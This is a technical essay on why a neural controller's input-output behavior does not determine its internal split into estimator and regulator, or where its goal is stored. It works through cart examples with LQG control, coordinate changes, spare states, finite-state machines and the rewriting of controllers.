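# Non-identifiability of a neural network's internal decomposition from its input-output behavior

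## The separation principle and the question it raises about neural networks

A neural network is a function built from many simple units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units (the weights) until the outputs score well on some task. The network's input-output behavior is the output it gives for each input, or for each history of inputs if it has a memory. This leaves out every step in between. Non-identifiability means that more than one internal organization fits the same behavior, so even complete knowledge of the behavior would not reveal the organization. An internal property is identifiable if the data in question determine it uniquely, apart from explicitly stated differences that don't matter, such as how the units are numbered.

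Networks that control a system are a specific case of this problem. Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems by feedback, has a theorem called the separation principle. It shows that, under certain conditions, the best controller can consist of an estimator, which turns noisy measurements into an estimate of the world's state, followed by a regulator, which turns that estimate into an action. Only the regulator depends on the goal. The theorem is not enough to show that a trained network that does the same task equally well contains the same two parts, with the goal in the regulator.

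### A controller in two parts

Let $x(t)$ be the position of a cart on a rail at time step $t$. A controller moves the cart by an amount $u(t)$, a random disturbance $w(t)$ moves it as well, and a sensor gives the position with a random error $v(t)$:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), \qquad y(t) = x(t) + v(t).$$

The controller has to keep the cart near a setpoint $r$ without pushing too hard. Its cost at each step is

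$$q\,(x(t) - r)^2 + u(t)^2,$$

where $q$ fixes how much a miss costs relative to effort. The two-part controller for this system (control theorists call the system the plant) carries one number from step to step, the estimate $\hat x(t)$:

$$\hat x(t+1) = \hat x(t) + u(t) + L\,\big(y(t) - \hat x(t)\big),$$
$$u(t) = -K\,\big(\hat x(t) - r\big).$$

The first line is the estimator. It moves the old estimate by the known action, then corrects it by a fraction $L$ of the gap between the sensor reading and the estimate. The weight on the latest reading ranges from almost none when $L$ is near 0 to almost all when $L$ is near 1. The second line is the regulator, which sets the action to close a fraction $K$ of the estimated distance to the setpoint in one step. The action at time $t$ uses readings only up to time $t-1$, because the estimate does not yet include $y(t)$.

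If the controller runs for a long time and the aim is the lowest average cost, the best $K$ and $L$ are constants, and for this plant they satisfy

$$\frac{K^2}{1-K} = q, \qquad \frac{L^2}{1-L} = \frac{\text{variance of } w}{\text{variance of } v}.$$

The noise does not appear in the equation for $K$, and neither $q$ nor $r$ appears in the equation for $L$. An engineer can therefore design $K$ and $L$ separately, and the combined controller will still be the best possible one. This result is called the separation principle. Stanford's lecture slides *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control with Partial State Observation* describe the procedure as estimating the state while ignoring the control problem, then using the estimate as if it were the actual state. Engineers call the estimator a Kalman filter, the regulator a linear quadratic regulator, and the combination an LQG (linear quadratic Gaussian)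 controller.

The reason it works fits in a few lines. Write $e(t) = x(t) - \hat x(t)$ for the estimation error. Subtracting the estimator's equation from the plant's gives

$$e(t+1) = (1-L)\,e(t) + w(t) - L\,v(t).$$

The action has cancelled, so the regulator cannot make the estimate better or worse. Given the readings so far, the expected cost of a miss is $q(\hat x - r)^2$ plus $q$ times the variance of the error. No action can change that variance, so the regulator can lower the expected cost only by controlling $\hat x$. Since $\hat x$ moves by the same rule as the cart, with a different noise term, the remaining problem is that of controlling a perfectly visible cart.

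The cancellation is harder to justify in continuous time. In *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, Georgiou and Lindquist (2011) describe a common mistake in the early literature, where writers assumed without proof that the error variance did not depend on the control. This left open the possibility that a nonlinear control law might extract extra information from the data. The problem does not arise when there is a delay between reading and action, as in the cart's controller.

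### The conditions, and what happens without them

The argument used linear dynamics and measurements, Gaussian noise with known variances, a quadratic cost, and an estimator with access to the actions taken. Some of these conditions matter much more than others.

Gaussian noise is the least essential assumption. Georgiou and Lindquist prove separation for linear systems with a much wider class of noise, including noise with jumps. The conditional mean of the state, which may be a nonlinear function of the readings, then replaces the Kalman filter's estimate. Wrong variances do modest damage in the cart example, where they give the wrong $L$ and make the estimate noisier than necessary. If the cost is not quadratic, the regulator's best action can depend on how uncertain the estimate is. For example, a cart may need to stay further from the end of the rail when the sensor is poor.

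If the estimator has no access to the actions, the term $u(t)$ disappears from its equation and reappears in the estimation error. The error then depends on $K$ and $r$, so the two designs are no longer independent. For $K = L = \tfrac12$, the controller still brings the cart to the setpoint on average, but slowly. Deviations shrink in a long oscillation by a factor of about 0.87 per step, whereas with the complete controller the factor approaches one half.

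Actions can also change the quality of the measurements. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, works an example on the same plant, with a disturbance of variance 1 and a sensor that gets worse away from the origin (its noise variance is $1 + x^2$). Starting from an estimate of 0, the controller can stay or move to 2. If it stays, it should give the next reading a weight of 2/3. If it moves, the weight drops to 2/7, and the reading carries about a third as much information. Control theorists call this a dual effect because the action both moves the state and changes how well the controller can know it. The best action may then be one that looks wasteful but gains enough information to be worth taking.

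A controller that ignores this can do very badly. Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, study linear systems in which the action multiplies the state inside the measurement. In a two-step scalar case, they choose parameters so that the standard LQG action exactly cancels the state's contribution to the measurement. Under a further condition on the sensor noise, that action is a local maximum of the cost it was meant to minimize. Two different first actions are equally optimal, and neither is a linear function of the estimate. They also describe a controller that starts with an estimate of zero, so it takes an action of zero, measures nothing, and stays at zero permanently.

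A weaker kind of separation survives in many such cases. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) treats models far more general than the cart, in which the estimator must provide the whole conditional distribution of the state, and an actuator computes the action from it. The strong version, in which the controller can use the mean alone as if it were the true state, is called certainty equivalence. According to Corva, Bar-Shalom and Tse published a theorem in 1974 that, for linear dynamics and quadratic cost, certainty equivalence holds if and only if the actions have no dual effect on the error variance. In *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, Derpich and Yüksel found an error in one direction of the proof and gave a counterexample in which certainty equivalence holds even though the actions affect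 estimation. So even in control theory, we can't tell why the best controller can treat its estimate as certain just from the fact that it does.

### Baltieri and Buckley on minds with separate parts

Cognitive science has its own version of the two-part controller. Jerry Fodor argued in 1983 that perception and motor control are modules, components with restricted access to what the rest of the mind contains. Susan Hurley later called this picture the "classical sandwich", because it places cognition between perception and action. The idea is notoriously vague, and *The modularity of action and perception revisited* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2018) proposes the separation principle as a formal criterion for it. By this criterion, a mind has separate perception and action if it meets the conditions under which estimation and control can be separated. Critics of the sandwich often cite fast feedback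 from the environment, but such feedback does not count against separation, since the cart's controller runs in a feedback loop and separates perfectly.

Baltieri and Buckley's argument depends on the last condition, the estimator's access to the actions. They allow that a living system might be approximately separable even though it is nonlinear and its noise need not be Gaussian. But they hold that access to the actions can't be approximate in this way, because a copy of the motor command is either there or not. Active inference, a theory of brain function associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, has no such copy. In this theory, an agent predicts its own sensations, including those from its muscles and joints, and simple reflexes then move the body to reduce the difference between the predicted and actual sensations. Baltieri and Buckley conclude that active inference drops both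 the separation principle and the modularity of perception and action.

This seems too strong in two ways. It presents the conditions as necessary as well as sufficient, which Georgiou and Lindquist's result for non-Gaussian noise contradicts. It also treats the copy of the motor command as all or nothing, when the copy can be partial. If the cart's estimator receives only a fraction $c$ of the action, the error gains a term $(1-c)\,u(t)$, which shrinks smoothly to zero as $c$ approaches 1. Approximate separation therefore makes as much sense here as it does for nearly linear dynamics.

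In the follow-up paper, *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) simulate both kinds of agent. Each agent has to bring a one-kilogram block on a frictionless surface to rest at the origin, from five random starting positions and velocities. Both succeed, but the LQG agent estimates position and velocity accurately, while the active inference agent's estimates are very inaccurate. The active inference agent's internal model includes an imaginary spring that pulls the block toward the origin and an imaginary damper that slows it down. The mismatch between the imagined motion and the sensed motion drives the action, so an agent of this kind with accurate estimates would have no mismatch to act on. The target is therefore part of what looks like the agent's model of the world. A researcher who expected to find a truthful estimator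 in this agent, with a goal stored downstream of it, would misinterpret the agent's internal structure.

This shows that a controller can be competent without the split, but not that two controllers can behave identically and differ inside, because these two behave differently. When Baltieri and Buckley add an outside force that neither agent's model includes, the LQG agents drift away from the target while the active inference agents stay on it. The active inference agents amount to a PID controller, a standard industrial design that accumulates past errors and so cancels a constant force. The two also have different inputs, since only the active inference agents receive a measurement of acceleration.

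An active inference agent can still be modular. A later form of the theory selects actions by minimizing expected free energy, which scores both progress toward preferred outcomes and expected gains in information. *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models* (Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries, 2021) proves that the terms rewarding information are constant in linear Gaussian systems, so only goal-seeking affects the choice of action. Corva describes the resulting agent as behaviorally indistinguishable from a Kalman filter that feeds a controller. The 2019 agents are nonmodular because they lack a copy of the action and their model includes goals.

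### The missing step

The inference at issue is that if the optimal solution to the task factors into an estimator and a regulator, and the network behaves optimally, then the network contains an estimator and a regulator.

The first premise is that there is at least one two-part way of computing a certain function, the rule that assigns an action to every history of readings. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* calls the estimator followed by the actuator "an equivalent on-line realization" of the optimal strategy. A realization is a particular set of internal equations or weights that produces a given behavior, and the word "an" allows for others. The second premise is that the network's behavior matches the same function. The conclusion also requires a third premise, which the separation principle does not supply: that every realization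 of this function, or at least every one that training is likely to produce, has the same two parts.

The cart supplies a counterexample to the version with "every". Let $q = \tfrac12$ and let the disturbance have half the variance of the sensor error, so that $K = L = \tfrac12$. Putting the regulator's action into the estimator's equation gives

$$\hat x(t+1) = \tfrac12\, r + \tfrac12\, y(t).$$

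The old estimate has dropped out, and the next action is

$$u(t+1) = \tfrac14\,\big(r - y(t)\big).$$

A device that multiplies the last reading by $-\tfrac14$ and adds the constant $r/4$ produces the same actions as the optimal two-part controller from the second action onward, for every history of readings. But it has no variable that holds an estimate and no step that compares an estimate with a setpoint.

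The estimate is still implicit in the device only in the sense that anyone who knows $r$ can compute $\hat x$ from the reading, and in that sense the bare sensor contains an estimator too. A more useful claim about a network is that one part does the estimating and another does the regulating. In this device, however, the two gains have merged into the single multiplier $KL = \tfrac14$, and they cannot be recovered from their product. For example, the settings $K = 0.6$, $L = 0.4$ and $K = 0.4$, $L = 0.6$ both produce the rule $u(t+1) = 0.24\,(r - y(t))$. The first is optimal when misses are penalized heavily and the cart is fairly steady, the second when misses are penalized less and the cart is jumpy. Without independent knowledge of the noise, we cannot infer from the actions how heavily the controller weighs its goal.

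The example is special because the old estimate drops out only when $K + L = 1$. For other values, the optimal controller has to carry a number from one step to the next, and so does any system that matches its behavior exactly. Behavior therefore partly constrains the internals. Some freedom remains, at least to represent the carried number in other internal coordinates, but how much is a separate question.

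The conclusion could still be true of a particular network. A network trained on the cart might well contain a separate estimator and regulator, and training might even favor that arrangement. One would need evidence beyond the network's driving behavior to find out.

### What "behaves optimally" covers

In practice, nobody observes the second premise directly. Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output on every possible input, and no finite test can establish that. A test can only establish agreement on a distribution, meaning the kinds of input that the tester tried. For example, if the tests never put the cart more than ten meters from the setpoint, a network that follows the optimal rule within ten meters and does nothing beyond that will pass every test.

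A good score is even weaker evidence, since controllers can reach similar average costs with different actions. In the 2019 simulations, someone who recorded only whether the block ended up near the origin could not have told the two kinds of agent apart until the outside force was applied. For the cart, exactly optimal controllers must agree almost completely, because the quadratic cost makes the best action unique for each history and Gaussian noise can produce any history of readings. But test scores can establish only that a controller is close to optimal. In the case from Sattar and colleagues, two first actions tie, so even exact optimality does not determine the behavior.

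Functional equivalence, meaning that two networks give the same output on every input, is the useful assumption for finding the most that behavior could reveal. Further testing cannot distinguish two such networks, even if they differ internally. When networks are only known to agree on the tested inputs, an internal difference may still change their behavior on an input nobody has tried.

### Weights, activations and the place of a goal

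"The inside" of a network can also mean several things. The weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. Activations are the values the units take while the network processes a particular input. In the two-part controller, $K$, $L$ and $r$ correspond to weights, and $\hat x(t)$ is an activation. If an operator could choose a new setpoint for each run, $r$ would be an input and would appear among the activations. A decomposition divides the computation into parts with different roles, such as estimating the world and pursuing a goal. It describes what the numbers do, and a complete list of weights and activations does not include that description. One role may be spread over many units, and several quantities may share the same units, which is called superposition.

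Results about one of these may not apply to another. Two networks can have different weights and the same decomposition, for example if one is a copy of the other with its units renumbered. So a proof that a network's behavior does not determine its weights leaves open whether it determines the decomposition.

The decomposition matters to anyone who hopes to read off the goal a network has learned, or to change it without retraining the whole network. This requires the goal to be localized, meaning that a small, specifiable part of the network carries it, and changing that part changes the goal and little else. The two-part controller is ideal in this respect. Overwriting $r$ makes the cart settle somewhere else, while the estimation error still follows the same equation. Changing $K$ makes the cart approach the same setpoint faster or slower.

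The one-line device gives the same actions but has no separate parameter for the setpoint. Its rule is $u = b - c\,y$, with $b = r/4$ and $c = \tfrac14$. The cart comes to rest on average where the action is zero, at $b/c$. Changing either $b$ or $c$ moves the setpoint, but changing $c$ also alters how strongly the device responds to every reading. If $c$ alone is doubled, the cart settles at $r/2$. The behavior clearly shows that the device holds the cart at $r$, but the device contains $r$ only as the ratio of these two parameters.

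## One optimal controller, many internal forms

The cart's optimal controller has to carry a number from step to step unless its two gains add up to one. For one set of gains, $K = 0.5$ and $L = 0.3$, it can be worked out in full how much the controller's behavior constrains its internal form. The analysis starts with the setpoint $r$ at zero.

### The controller as one recurrent unit

With these gains the two-part controller is

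$$\hat x(t+1) = \hat x(t) + u(t) + 0.3\,\big(y(t) - \hat x(t)\big), \qquad u(t) = -0.5\,\hat x(t).$$

Putting the action into the first equation leaves $1 - 0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$ of the old estimate. Writing $z$ for the carried number, since what it stands for is about to become unclear, gives

$$z(t+1) = 0.2\,z(t) + 0.3\,y(t), \qquad u(t) = -0.5\,z(t).$$

This is a recurrent neural network (one that feeds its past values back in) with a single linear unit and three weights. The input weight is still $L$ and the output weight is still $-K$, but the recurrent weight is $1 - K - L$, which combines the plant's dynamics, the regulator and the estimator in a single number. Strengthening the regulator therefore requires changing two weights together. For example, raising $K$ to 0.6 changes the output weight to $-0.6$ and the recurrent weight to 0.1.

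An observer who sees only readings and actions sees even less of the two parts. If the unit starts at zero, its actions are

$$u(t) = -0.15\,\big[\,y(t-1) + 0.2\,y(t-2) + 0.04\,y(t-3) + \dots\big].$$

The only two numbers here are the factor 0.15, which is $KL$, and the 0.2 by which older readings fade, which is $1 - K - L$. So the behavior fixes the product of the gains at 0.15 and their sum at 0.8, which makes them the two roots of $s^2 - 0.8s + 0.15 = 0$, 0.3 and 0.5. The behavior does not determine which root is $K$.

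### Exchanging the gains

The controller with $K = 0.3$ and $L = 0.5$ reduces to

$$z(t+1) = 0.2\,z(t) + 0.5\,y(t), \qquad u(t) = -0.3\,z(t).$$

Suppose both controllers start at zero and receive the readings 10, 8 and 6. The first controller stores the numbers 3, 3 and 2.4, and the second stores 5, 5 and 4. Both take the actions $-1.5$, $-1.5$ and $-1.2$. They will take the same actions for any readings, because the second controller's number is always $5/3$ times the first's.

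The two designs come from different problems, as they did for the memoryless device. With unit action cost and unit measurement noise, the formulas for the gains give $q = 0.5^2/0.5 = 0.5$ and a disturbance variance of $0.3^2/0.7 = 9/70$, about 0.13, for the first controller. For the second, the two values are swapped, so the penalty on misses is about a quarter as large and the disturbance has nearly four times the variance. Each controller is still optimal in both problems because the two take the same actions. In the first problem, the second controller acts optimally even though its internal number, read as a position, is $5/3$ of the best estimate.

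However, an observer can measure the noise separately, because it is a property of the cart and the sensor. If the disturbance variance is known to be $9/70$ and the agent is assumed to be optimal, then $L$ must be 0.3 and so $K$ must be 0.5. Measuring the noise also partly tests the assumption that the agent is optimal. If the two noise variances were equal, the optimal $L$ would be about 0.62, which is neither root, and the observer could conclude that the agent was not optimal for this cart.

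The reply works, but it assumes optimality to get from the noise to $L$, and an agent trained on one cart and observed on another would violate that assumption. Recovering $K$ also doesn't identify the agent's goal, because $K$ depends on the plant as well as on the cost. If each unit of action moved the cart by two units instead of one, the best $K$ for the same $q = 0.5$ would be about 0.37. Without knowing the motor, an observer who saw $K$ fall from 0.5 to 0.37 could not tell whether the motor had become more powerful or the agent's preference had weakened.

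And knowing the gains does not locate them in the network. For any nonzero number $a$, the unit

$$z(t+1) = 0.2\,z(t) + a\,y(t), \qquad u(t) = -\frac{0.15}{a}\,z(t)$$

gives the same actions again. With $a = 1$, the input weight is 1 and the output weight is $-0.15$. Neither gain appears anywhere in that network, although the observer has correctly worked out both.

### Moving the setpoint around

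Now let the setpoint be some $r$ other than zero, and go back to $K = 0.5$ and $L = 0.3$. The regulator's action is $-0.5\,\hat x + 0.5\,r$. The estimator receives a copy of the action, so the setpoint enters the estimator too:

$$z(t+1) = 0.2\,z(t) + 0.3\,y(t) + 0.5\,r, \qquad u(t) = -0.5\,z(t) + 0.5\,r.$$

In neural-network terms, each equation has acquired a bias, a constant that the unit adds whatever the input. The setpoint occupies both.

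The unit could instead carry the estimated distance from the setpoint, $\hat x - r$, rather than the estimated position. The output bias then vanishes and the update bias becomes $0.5r - 0.8r = -0.3r$. If the unit carries $\hat x - 0.625\,r$, the update bias vanishes and the output bias is $0.5r - 0.3125r = 0.1875r$. All of these networks take the same actions, provided that each one's start state is shifted to match. To check the last one, note that the cart comes to rest on average where the action is zero, which is at $z = 0.375\,r$. The unit stays at that value when $0.3\,y = 0.8 \times 0.375\,r = 0.3\,r$, so the cart rests at the setpoint $r$.

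| Where the setpoint is | Update bias | Output bias | What the unit carries | Resting place after someone sets the output bias to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equations | $0.5r$ | $0.5r$ | $\hat x$ | $-1.67r$ |
| Input side only | $-0.3r$ | $0$ | $\hat x - r$ | $r$ |
| Output side only | $0$ | $0.1875r$ | $\hat x - 0.625r$ | $0$ |

The last column shows why the setpoint's placement matters when editing a goal. The same edit sends one cart past the origin to the far side, does nothing to another, and brings a third to the origin. The setpoint can also be divided between the output bias and the update bias in any proportion, as long as the output bias minus 0.625 times the update bias equals $0.1875r$.

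The input-side network can also be read a second way, because its update can be written as $0.2\,z + 0.3\,(y - r)$. An engineer who wanted the cart at the origin and thought the sensor read $r$ too high would build a network with the same weights. So even someone who knew every weight could not tell whether $r$ is the controller's target or a correction for a faulty sensor. As with the noise, settling this requires outside information, in this case about whether the sensor is accurate, plus the assumption that the controller's model of the sensor is correct.

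The start state can also distinguish the placements. Many recurrent networks begin each run with their internal values at zero. If an observer knows this, the matching shifts are ruled out, and the first action of a run equals the output bias, which is $0.5r$, zero or $0.1875r$ depending on the placement. These differences then shrink by a factor of five at every step as long as the readings are the same, so the evidence comes mainly from the first moments of a run.

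*On the Optimization Landscape of Dynamic Output Feedback Linear Quadratic Control* (Duan, Cao and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for noiseless plants when the cost is a total over the whole run. This total includes the start-up phase, so changing the controller's internal coordinates changes the cost unless its start state changes with them. If the start state follows a fixed distribution that is suitably correlated with the plant's, training can come to rest at no more than one controller whose whole internal state affects its actions, and this determines the internal coordinates too. But a controller that always starts at zero has no such correlation, and its internal state can be rescaled without changing the cost.

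All of these networks merge the estimator with the regulator. A network with one more unit could keep them separate, with one unit holding the estimate and another computing the action, which feeds back into the estimate with a weight of one. The setpoint is then encoded in a single bias, on the action unit, and changing that bias changes only the setpoint. This network is functionally equivalent to the merged ones, so a goal localized in one realization can be spread over two places in another.

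### Changes of coordinates in larger controllers

A linear controller with $n$ internal numbers has the form

$$\xi(t+1) = A_c\,\xi(t) + B_c\,y(t), \qquad u(t) = C_c\,\xi(t),$$

where $\xi$ is the list of internal numbers and $A_c$, $B_c$ and $C_c$ are tables of weights. Choose any invertible $n \times n$ matrix $T$ and let the controller carry $T\xi$ instead of $\xi$. Its weights become

$$T A_c T^{-1}, \qquad T B_c, \qquad C_c T^{-1}.$$

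A reading that arrived $k+1$ steps ago affects the present action through the product $C_c A_c^k B_c$. In the new controller, each $T^{-1}$ in this product is next to a $T$ and cancels with it, so the action is the same. Control theorists call this change of coordinates a similarity transformation. The factor of $5/3$ between the two cart controllers is the case $n = 1$, and the moving setpoint adds a shift of the origin.

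A single unit can only be rescaled or have its sign flipped. With two or more, a similarity transformation can mix them so that no unit corresponds to a quantity an engineer would recognize. Alazard (2012), in *Control design and gain-scheduling using observer-based structures*, demonstrates this on a simple model of a missile whose state consists of its angle of attack and the rate at which that angle changes. He runs one controller in two realizations, and the missile flies the same path with both. In the first, built as an estimator with a regulator, the internal numbers settle onto the true angle and its rate after a short transient. In the second, they have no straightforward relation to either.

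Two realizations with the same input-output behavior can respond differently to the same kind of change in their weights. Alazard takes a second, faster controller and blends the weights of the first into those of the second over five seconds. In the estimator form, every intermediate controller stabilizes the missile, but in the other form the controller at the two-second mark does not, even though the first and last controllers behave exactly as they do in the estimator form.

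In *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Kalman (1963) asks the general question of when a system's measured responses to sharp pulses determine its internal equations. He proposes the term "realization" for a set of equations that produces those responses, and points out that the responses leave open which of the possibly very many realizations is the actual one. For linear systems, he shows that the responses determine only the part of the internal state that the inputs can influence (the controllable part) and that also influences the outputs (the observable part). If the equations do not change over time, any two realizations with the smallest possible number of states, now called minimal, differ only by a similarity transformation.

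Kalman's result is weaker for equations that change over time. He notes that one realization may then be stable and another unstable, although both give the same responses to pulses, so those responses can't show whether the system will settle down if left alone.

### Training a controller by gradient descent

Kalman's theorem compares systems whose behavior is already known to match. For a trained controller there is the further question of where training ends up. Zheng, Tang and Li (2021), in *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control*, treat the weights $A_c$, $B_c$ and $C_c$ as free numbers and the long-run average cost as a function of them. This is how a machine-learning researcher would set up the problem, with nothing in the setup that favors an estimator or a regulator. A stationary point is a setting of the weights at which the cost has zero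 slope in every direction, so that gradient descent has no direction in which to move. Their theorem is that every minimal stationary point with as many internal states as the plant is globally optimal and has the form

$$A_c = T(A - BK - LC)T^{-1}, \qquad B_c = -TL, \qquad C_c = KT^{-1}.$$

Here $A$, $B$ and $C$ describe the plant, $K$ and $L$ are the gains of the standard solution, and $T$ is any invertible matrix.

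If gradient descent stops at a minimal controller of this size, the controller is the textbook estimator and regulator in some set of internal coordinates. A researcher who knows the plant and the gains can find those coordinates and convert the controller back to its textbook form. The theorem rules out every other linear organization of that size.

The possible coordinate changes $T$ still form a family of dimension $n^2$, in two separate pieces, one for each sign of the determinant of $T$. The cart's network has three weights. Its behavior determines the sum and the product of the gains, and leaves one scale free, which can be positive or negative. For a plant with ten state variables, one sensor and one motor, the controller has 120 weights. Behavior determines 20 combinations of them and leaves 100 dimensions open. Whether the goal is localized depends on these open dimensions.

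One of the paper's test problems shows how a change of coordinates can hide a controller's gains. The plant has two state variables, and in the standard solution the two estimator gains and two regulator gains are all 5. The textbook realization has input weights of 5 and 5 and output weights of $-5$ and $-5$, so both sets of gains can be read directly from the weights. Zheng and colleagues also ran gradient descent on this problem, restricting the controller to a standard template that removes the redundant coordinates. From several random starting points, it reached a controller with input weights of 0 and 1 and output weights of 25 and $-50$, which computes the same function as the textbook realization.

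The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach an optimal controller. When gradient descent was free to adjust all the weights of this controller, it had not converged after 10,000 steps. Training can also stop at a controller that is not minimal, which may be worse than optimal. For example, if the plant is stable on its own, a controller that ignores its readings and never acts is a stationary point. The theorem also covers only linear controllers. Nonlinear networks have fewer symmetries of this kind, because changing the weights generally can't compensate for an arbitrary mixing of nonlinear units.

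### What spare states add

When a controller has more internal states than its behavior requires, its internals can vary by more than a change of coordinates without affecting that behavior. *Escaping High-order Saddles in Policy Optimization for Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives a standard form for the non-minimal stationary points. In this form, one block of states maps readings to actions, while a second block, disconnected from both, can follow any stable dynamics.

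This sounds harmless, since the second block only idles. But a spare state may also hold something meaningful. The 2021 paper contains an example with two plant variables, of which only the first carries a cost. The standard solution estimates both variables and acts on the first estimate alone:

$$\dot\xi_1 = -3\,\xi_1 + y, \qquad \dot\xi_2 = 5\,\xi_1 - 4\,\xi_2 - 4\,y, \qquad u = -2\,\xi_1,$$

where the dots stand for rates of change, because the example runs in continuous time. The second estimate never reaches the action, either directly or through the first. Replacing its equation by $\dot\xi_2 = -\xi_2$, a number that simply decays to zero, gives another optimal controller with identical behavior. No similarity transformation connects the two, because the spare states fade at different rates and a change of coordinates preserves those rates.

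So one of these controllers contains an estimate of the second variable and the other does not. A researcher cannot tell from a controller's behavior whether it contains such an estimate. Finding one inside the controller does not show that it has any effect, though a researcher who found the first controller's accurate, continually updated estimate might well conclude that the controller was using it.

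Zheng, Sun and their coauthors conjecture that the standard solution is minimal for almost every randomly chosen plant and cost. If so, examples like this one are rare when the controller has exactly as many states as the plant. But designers of neural networks usually don't know how many states the task needs, and provide many more. The extra states can hold unused estimates or duplicate one another. For instance, the cart's unit could be copied, with output weights of $-10$ and $9.5$ on the two copies. The actions would stay the same as long as the copies agreed, but an edit to either copy alone would have an enormous effect.

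### Machines with finitely many states

The problem also arises without continuous coordinates. In 1956, in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*, Edward Moore studied machines with a finite number of states, which an experimenter can probe only by giving inputs and watching outputs. His best-known theorem concerns a machine whose complete design the experimenter already knows. As presented in *Inexhaustible uncertainty*, a set of notes from the University of Auckland, the theorem is that there is a machine in which any two given states can be told apart by some experiment, but no experiment can determine which state the machine started in.

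A machine with four states, A, B, C and D, shows how this is possible. Its lamp is on only in D, and the experimenter can press button 0 or button 1.

| State | Lamp | After button 0 | After button 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | D | C |
| B | off | A | C |
| C | off | D | D |
| D | on | B | B |

Button 0 separates A from B, and button 1 separates A from C. But pressing 0 first sends both A and C to D, and pressing 1 first sends both A and B to C, so either press destroys the information the other would have revealed. An experimenter with several copies of the machine in the same starting state could try each button on a different copy.

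Copies are usually available for software, so this obstacle matters less for neural networks than for Moore's sealed boxes. Input-output behavior also determines more of the internal structure of a finite automaton than of a linear controller. By a standard result of automata theory, if two machines give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs from their start states, and neither has a superfluous state, then they have the same number of states and the same transitions between them, and differ only in how the states are named.

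Names matter, however, when the states are made of parts. Consider a thermostat that controls a heater and a cooler, with a button that switches the target between warm and cool. It needs four states, one for each combination of target and latest room reading, so two bits can store them. One bit could hold the target and the other the reading. Alternatively, the first bit could record whether the reading matches the target, while the second still holds the reading. When they don't match, the thermostat heats if the room is cool and cools if it is warm; otherwise it does nothing. Both versions behave identically and use the minimum number of states, but in the second, the target can be determined only from both bits together.

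### Rewriting any controller as an estimator and a regulator

Conversely, a controller that was not designed as an estimator and a set of gains can usually be rewritten in that form. Antsaklis (1987), in *Observer Based Block Realizations of Stabilizing Output Controllers*, starts from the fact that a controller which stabilizes a given plant can be realized this way. Alazard and Apkarian (1999), in *Exact observer-based structures for arbitrary compensators*, develop techniques for finding the estimator and the gains for compensators (controllers) of any order, because the rewritten form is simpler to implement and takes less memory.

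Alazard's later chapter sets out the procedure, and the cart is small enough to follow it by hand. The first step is to treat the plant and the controller as one system. Leaving out the noise, the cart with its one-unit controller follows

$$x(t+1) = x(t) - 0.5\,z(t), \qquad z(t+1) = 0.3\,x(t) + 0.2\,z(t).$$

This system has two modes, patterns of motion that keep their shape as they shrink. One is multiplied by 0.5 at each time step and the other by 0.7. In a two-part controller for this plant, one mode belongs to the regulator and has factor $1 - K$, and the other belongs to the estimator and has factor $1 - L$. The second step is to choose which mode belongs to the regulator. Choosing the 0.5 mode gives $K = 0.5$ and $L = 0.3$. In that mode $z$ equals $x$, so the unit counts as an estimate of the cart's position. Choosing the 0.7 mode gives $K = 0.3$ and $L = 0.5$. In that mode $z$ equals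 $0.6x$, so the same unit counts as an estimate of six tenths of the position.

The split is therefore not unique. Alazard notes that each admissible way of dividing up the modes gives its own solution. When the controller has as many states as the plant, dividing the modes means choosing $n$ of the $2n$. There are two ways to do this for the cart and up to 184,756 for a plant with ten state variables, though some choices may fail. If the controller has more states than the plant, the remaining modes go to a third component, which acts on the estimator's prediction errors.

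To choose among the forms, Alazard recommends assigning fast modes to the estimator, so that it is efficient, and the modes closest to the plant's own to the regulator. For the cart, these rules select $K = 0.3$ and $L = 0.5$. An engineer who had designed the controller with these gains swapped would not get her original design back. The rules are meant to give a convenient implementation, and it would be a mistake to read their result as the controller's real structure.

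The procedure doesn't work for every controller. Yagoubi and Chevrel (2002), in *Direct Versus Indirect Observer-Based H Control Design*, describe this kind of rewriting as easy to apply to most controllers with as many states as the plant, but subject to some restrictive conditions. Alazard gives a simple controller for which the only possible gains are the complex numbers $1 + i$ and $1 - i$. The gains for the cart also become complex if the output weight of the one-unit network is changed from $-0.5$ to $-0.6$ and everything else stays the same. They would have to add up to 0.8 and multiply to 0.18, which no two real numbers do. The edited controller still brings the cart to the setpoint, but it has no two-part form with real gains for this plant, and it is not optimal for any choice of $q$ and noise variances. So behavior can sometimes rule out the two-part description, and an observer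 who finds that the description fits learns a little.

How much an observer can infer about a controller's goal from its behavior depends on which goals the observer is willing to consider. For the cart, the function to be minimized had a fixed form with one unknown, $q$, which is why the edited controller could fail to be optimal. Alazard also treats the inverse problem of finding a control problem that a given controller solves. Under mild conditions, for practically any controller that stabilizes the plant, his construction produces a problem whose unique optimal solution is that controller. In the simplest case, the function to be minimized measures the gap between the action taken and the action that the controller's own feedback rule would give if applied to the true state. To infer a goal from optimal behavior, an observer therefore has to restrict the candidate goals in advance, using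 something other than the behavior.

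## When a network's function fixes its weights

A linear controller's internal coordinates can be mixed freely only because its tables of weights multiply one another directly. Most neural networks put a nonlinear function between layers of weights, which removes most of this freedom. The usual choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The best case for learning about a network's inside from its behavior is a network whose input-output function determines every weight, apart from the numbering of the neurons and one scale per neuron. Mathematicians have proved that some ReLU networks have this property.

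### Reordering, scaling and sign flips

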